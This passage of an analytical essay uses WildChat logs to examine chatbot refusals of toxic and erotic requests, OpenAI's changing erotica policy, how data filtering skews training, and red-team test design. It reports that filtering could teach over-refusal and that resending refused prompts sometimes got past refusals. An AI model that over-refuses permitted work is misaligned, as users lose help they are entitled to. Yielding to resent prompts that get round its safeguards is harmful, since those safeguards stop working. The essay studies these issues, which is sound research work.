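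In the 2023 draft, Zhao and colleagues also guessed that users send fewer toxic prompts when a chatbot refuses them. They based this on the monthly rates of toxic requests and toxic replies, which tended to move together. But the drop in requests could instead cause the drop in replies, because a chatbot that gets fewer toxic requests has fewer occasions to give toxic replies. The guess does not appear in the final paper.

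The published version has about 993,000 more turns than the draft, mostly from November 2023 to April 2024. Subtracting the draft's flagged turns from the published version's gives approximate rates for the added turns.

| | Flagged user turns | Flagged chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, April to November 2023 | 10.82% | 7.77% |
| Turns added later (calculated) | 9.9% | 4.6% |

The rate of replies flagged as toxic fell by about two-fifths, while the rate for requests fell by less than a tenth. If refusals strongly discouraged toxic requests, the rate for requests should have fallen further. This comparison assumes that the team cleaned and scored both versions of the data the same way, and the later users may have been different people. Flagged replies could also have fallen because the chatbot wrote more mildly rather than because it refused more often.

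Deshmukh and colleagues have more direct evidence from story prompts in the later release of WildChat. They used a classifier called WildGuard to detect refusals, and found that the chatbots refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. After a chatbot refused a sensitive prompt, 17% of the prompts that followed were resends. Resending sometimes worked, so people had a reason to try it.

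These figures show that many of the users who stayed after a refusal were not discouraged. They can't show how many people a refusal put off, because someone who gives up sends no next prompt and so isn't counted. Refusals were also not the main reason people kept going, since users revised explicit stories more than other stories even where the chatbot never refused.

The draft's guess could still be right for casual users. One way to check would be to track the same IP addresses before and after the June 2023 update, although some users' IP addresses would have changed.

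### Three ways to answer a request for erotica

A developer can have a chatbot refuse to write an erotic story, write it without the explicit scenes, or write what the user asked for.

The main argument for letting chatbots write adult fiction is adults' freedom. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended a plan to allow erotica by arguing that the company is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The WildChat data also support a practical argument. If the refusal rates above hold for all 275,635 story prompts in the study by Deshmukh and colleagues, about nine in ten refusals were of explicit prompts, so allowing adult fiction would remove most of the refusals that story writers get.

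The best argument for refusing sexual requests is that developers have trouble allowing only the acceptable ones. According to techyes, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI has had difficulty permitting erotica while blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex. At one point, the company's age-prediction system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT has around 100 million young users, so that error rate could expose some 12 million of them to erotica.

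Advisers to OpenAI also warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. WildChat is weak evidence on whether this happens. Gupta and colleagues found users requesting the same story for months and compared the habit to consuming pornography, but they made no claim about its effects. They don't know who the users were or why they wanted the stories, so the heavy repetition could reflect compulsion or just a hobby.

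A chatbot could compromise by helping with part of a request, for example by writing the plot and the romance but ending the scene before it becomes explicit. It would need to tell the user what it had left out. Partial help suits a user whose novel contains one sex scene, and it does less damage than a refusal when a detector has misread an innocent request. It does little for someone who wanted the explicit scene. WildChat's refusal rates don't measure partial help, because the classification has only two categories, refusals and everything else.

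OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, once ruled out all sexual content. In February 2025 the company relaxed that rule to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, a change it presented as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the new rule that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited".

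According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's rules barred models from producing sexual content involving minors, even by transforming text that the user supplied. Erotica was in a separate "sensitive" category, which models could write in some contexts and could transform, for example by translating it. WildChat's published figures use one "sexual" label for both, so they can't show how many requests fell into each category.

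In October 2025 Altman announced that adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI planned a text-only feature for the start of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

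In September 2026, ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date and the limits on erotica still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI published a new Model Spec in October. Mowshowitz (2026) judged it "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

OpenAI now does more than refuse requests that sexualise children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures in November 2026 to interrupt such behaviour and direct people to help. Technopolis News reports that ChatGPT shows a warning and suspends the account for 24 hours, and that repeat offenders risk losing it permanently. Unlike a refusal alone, a suspension stops the user from immediately sending the request again. WildChat's chatbots had no accounts to suspend. The same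 penalty would be hard to defend for adult fiction, because detectors often disagree about what is toxic.

### What filtering does to training data

Zhao and colleagues used WildChat to train Meta's Llama-2 7B into a chatbot called WildLlama. On MT-bench, which tests skills such as writing, reasoning and coding, it scored 6.35 out of 10, slightly higher than two open models of the same size. In a footnote to the draft, they argue that toxic conversations don't stop a model from learning to follow instructions, as long as developers filter the data and take safety measures during training.

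MT-bench doesn't measure safety, so WildLlama's score doesn't show whether it also learned to comply with toxic requests. There is some reason to worry that it did. Its training data was collected up to 16 July 2023, and about four-fifths of that period came before OpenAI's June update, including the two months when the detectors flagged replies more often than requests.

Removing every conversation with a flagged turn, the obvious remedy, also throws away useful examples. When a user asks for something vile and the chatbot declines well, the filter removes the good refusal along with the request. The draft's footnote suggests that ChatGPT's successful refusals could teach other models to handle such requests.

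The published totals give a minimum for how many turns are at stake. The detectors flagged 10.46% of requests but only 6.58% of replies. Even if every flagged reply followed a flagged request, 3.88% of turns would have a flagged request and an unflagged reply:

0.0388 × 2,639,415 ≈ 102,000

Someone would have to sort these replies before using them for training, because some are refusals, some are mild answers, and some are ordinary answers to requests that a detector flagged by mistake.

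Filtering also leaves much explicit text in the data and skews which refusals remain. Most of the remaining refusals are replies to requests that neither detector flagged, some of which were harmful but politely worded and some harmless. The filtered data could therefore contain few refusals of openly toxic requests and a fair number of needless ones, which might teach a model over-refusal (declining requests it should answer).

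Training a model on all the raw logs would also cause problems. ChatGPT's refusals from 2023 follow that year's rules, and a developer who now permits some adult fiction would not want to copy them. Power users would also have far too much influence on the model. It would be better to keep the flagged requests, remove near-copies, and write new replies that follow the developer's current policy. This takes more work than filtering, but it preserves users' actual requests, which are the most valuable part of the data.

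### Why counts cannot set priorities

Red-teamers have limited time, and WildChat's category figures might seem to tell them where to spend it. OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.93% of user turns for sexual content and 0.05% for self-harm:

5.93 / 0.05 ≈ 119

The paper rounds its percentages, so the true ratio could be from about 108 to 132. If total harm is the number of cases times the average harm per case, the two categories do equal harm only if the average self-harm case is about 119 times as harmful as the average case in the other category.

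The average harm could easily be greater for requests labeled self-harm than for those labeled sexual, but nobody has measured it for either group. Most explicit requests in WildChat were for fiction, and an erotic story written for an adult may do no harm, while a bad reply to a suicidal person could contribute to a death. But the self-harm label can also cover fiction, and the sexual label can cover material about children.

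Red-teamers also need to know how often a model gets each kind of request wrong:

expected harm = number of requests × chance of a bad reply × harm from a bad reply

Suppose a chatbot mishandled 10% of sexual requests and 1% of self-harm requests. Each bad reply about self-harm would then have to be about 1,190 times as harmful as each bad reply to a sexual request for the two categories to cause equal total harm. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on the harm done by bad replies. WildChat roughly estimates the number of requests on one website but provides no reliable measure of that harm.

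WildChat may be too small to contain the most serious cases. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, cite a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. At that rate, 200 referrals in a quarter would be very roughly one for every 1.2 billion messages. One referral can involve many messages, and the number of referrals depends on what OpenAI chooses to refer, but WildChat's 2.6 million turns would probably contain no such case.

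OpenAI still changes its rules because of rare dangers. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reports that the company has tightened what ChatGPT tells teenagers about firearms, even when a question "appears harmless". Most teenagers who ask about guns presumably mean no harm, so OpenAI is accepting some over-refusal to prevent a few terrible outcomes. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on how many useful answers they block and how many attacks they prevent, and OpenAI has published neither number.

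A written rule also doesn't guarantee how a chatbot will behave. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers and found that its safeguards did not work as promised. Only this kind of testing can supply the middle term of the formula.

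### What real logs add to invented tests

Logs are more useful for deciding how to word test prompts than for choosing their subjects. The story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues collected had a median length of 114 words, and a quarter were longer than 309. Tests of story writing usually use short, fixed prompts. Gupta and colleagues argue that test prompts should have the detail and repetition of real ones, and the same applies to safety tests. A model that refuses a one-line request might respond differently when the same request appears in a page of plot and character notes.

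Real users also spread their attempts across conversations. When Deshmukh and colleagues traced each revised story prompt to the version it came from, 94.2% of the earlier versions were in a different conversation. A test or monitoring system that examines conversations one at a time would miss that most of these prompts were revisions.

Red-teamers can imitate such behaviour without copying anyone's private messages. Deshmukh and colleagues sorted users' edits by type, such as changing a character or adding to the plot, and had a language model make similar edits to 500 real prompts. They measured how much each edit changed the wording and meaning of the prompt and of the resulting story, and compared these changes with those from a real user's edit. The average distance from the real edits was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when the model made varied small edits without the list of types. The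 experiment covered only fiction, but the same method could generate realistic variants of requests a chatbot should refuse and of harmless ones it should answer.

Developers can also use old prompts to test new models. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 single-turn WildChat conversations. The newer models failed much less often than the originals, but users would still probably not have complained about most of the failures. In the larger set of 100,000 original conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failures, so a developer who waits for complaints will miss most of them.

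That study can't show whether newer models handle toxic requests better, because Potts and Sudhof left out jailbreak attempts, explicit conversations and those that ended in an immediate refusal. Someone could repeat it with the flagged prompts, but the results would cover only first replies, since nobody knows how the original users would have responded to a different chatbot. The results would also describe the bare models rather than finished products, which can have extra safeguards. And because WildChat is public, its prompts may be in newer models' training data, so it would be better for red-teamers to reword them first.
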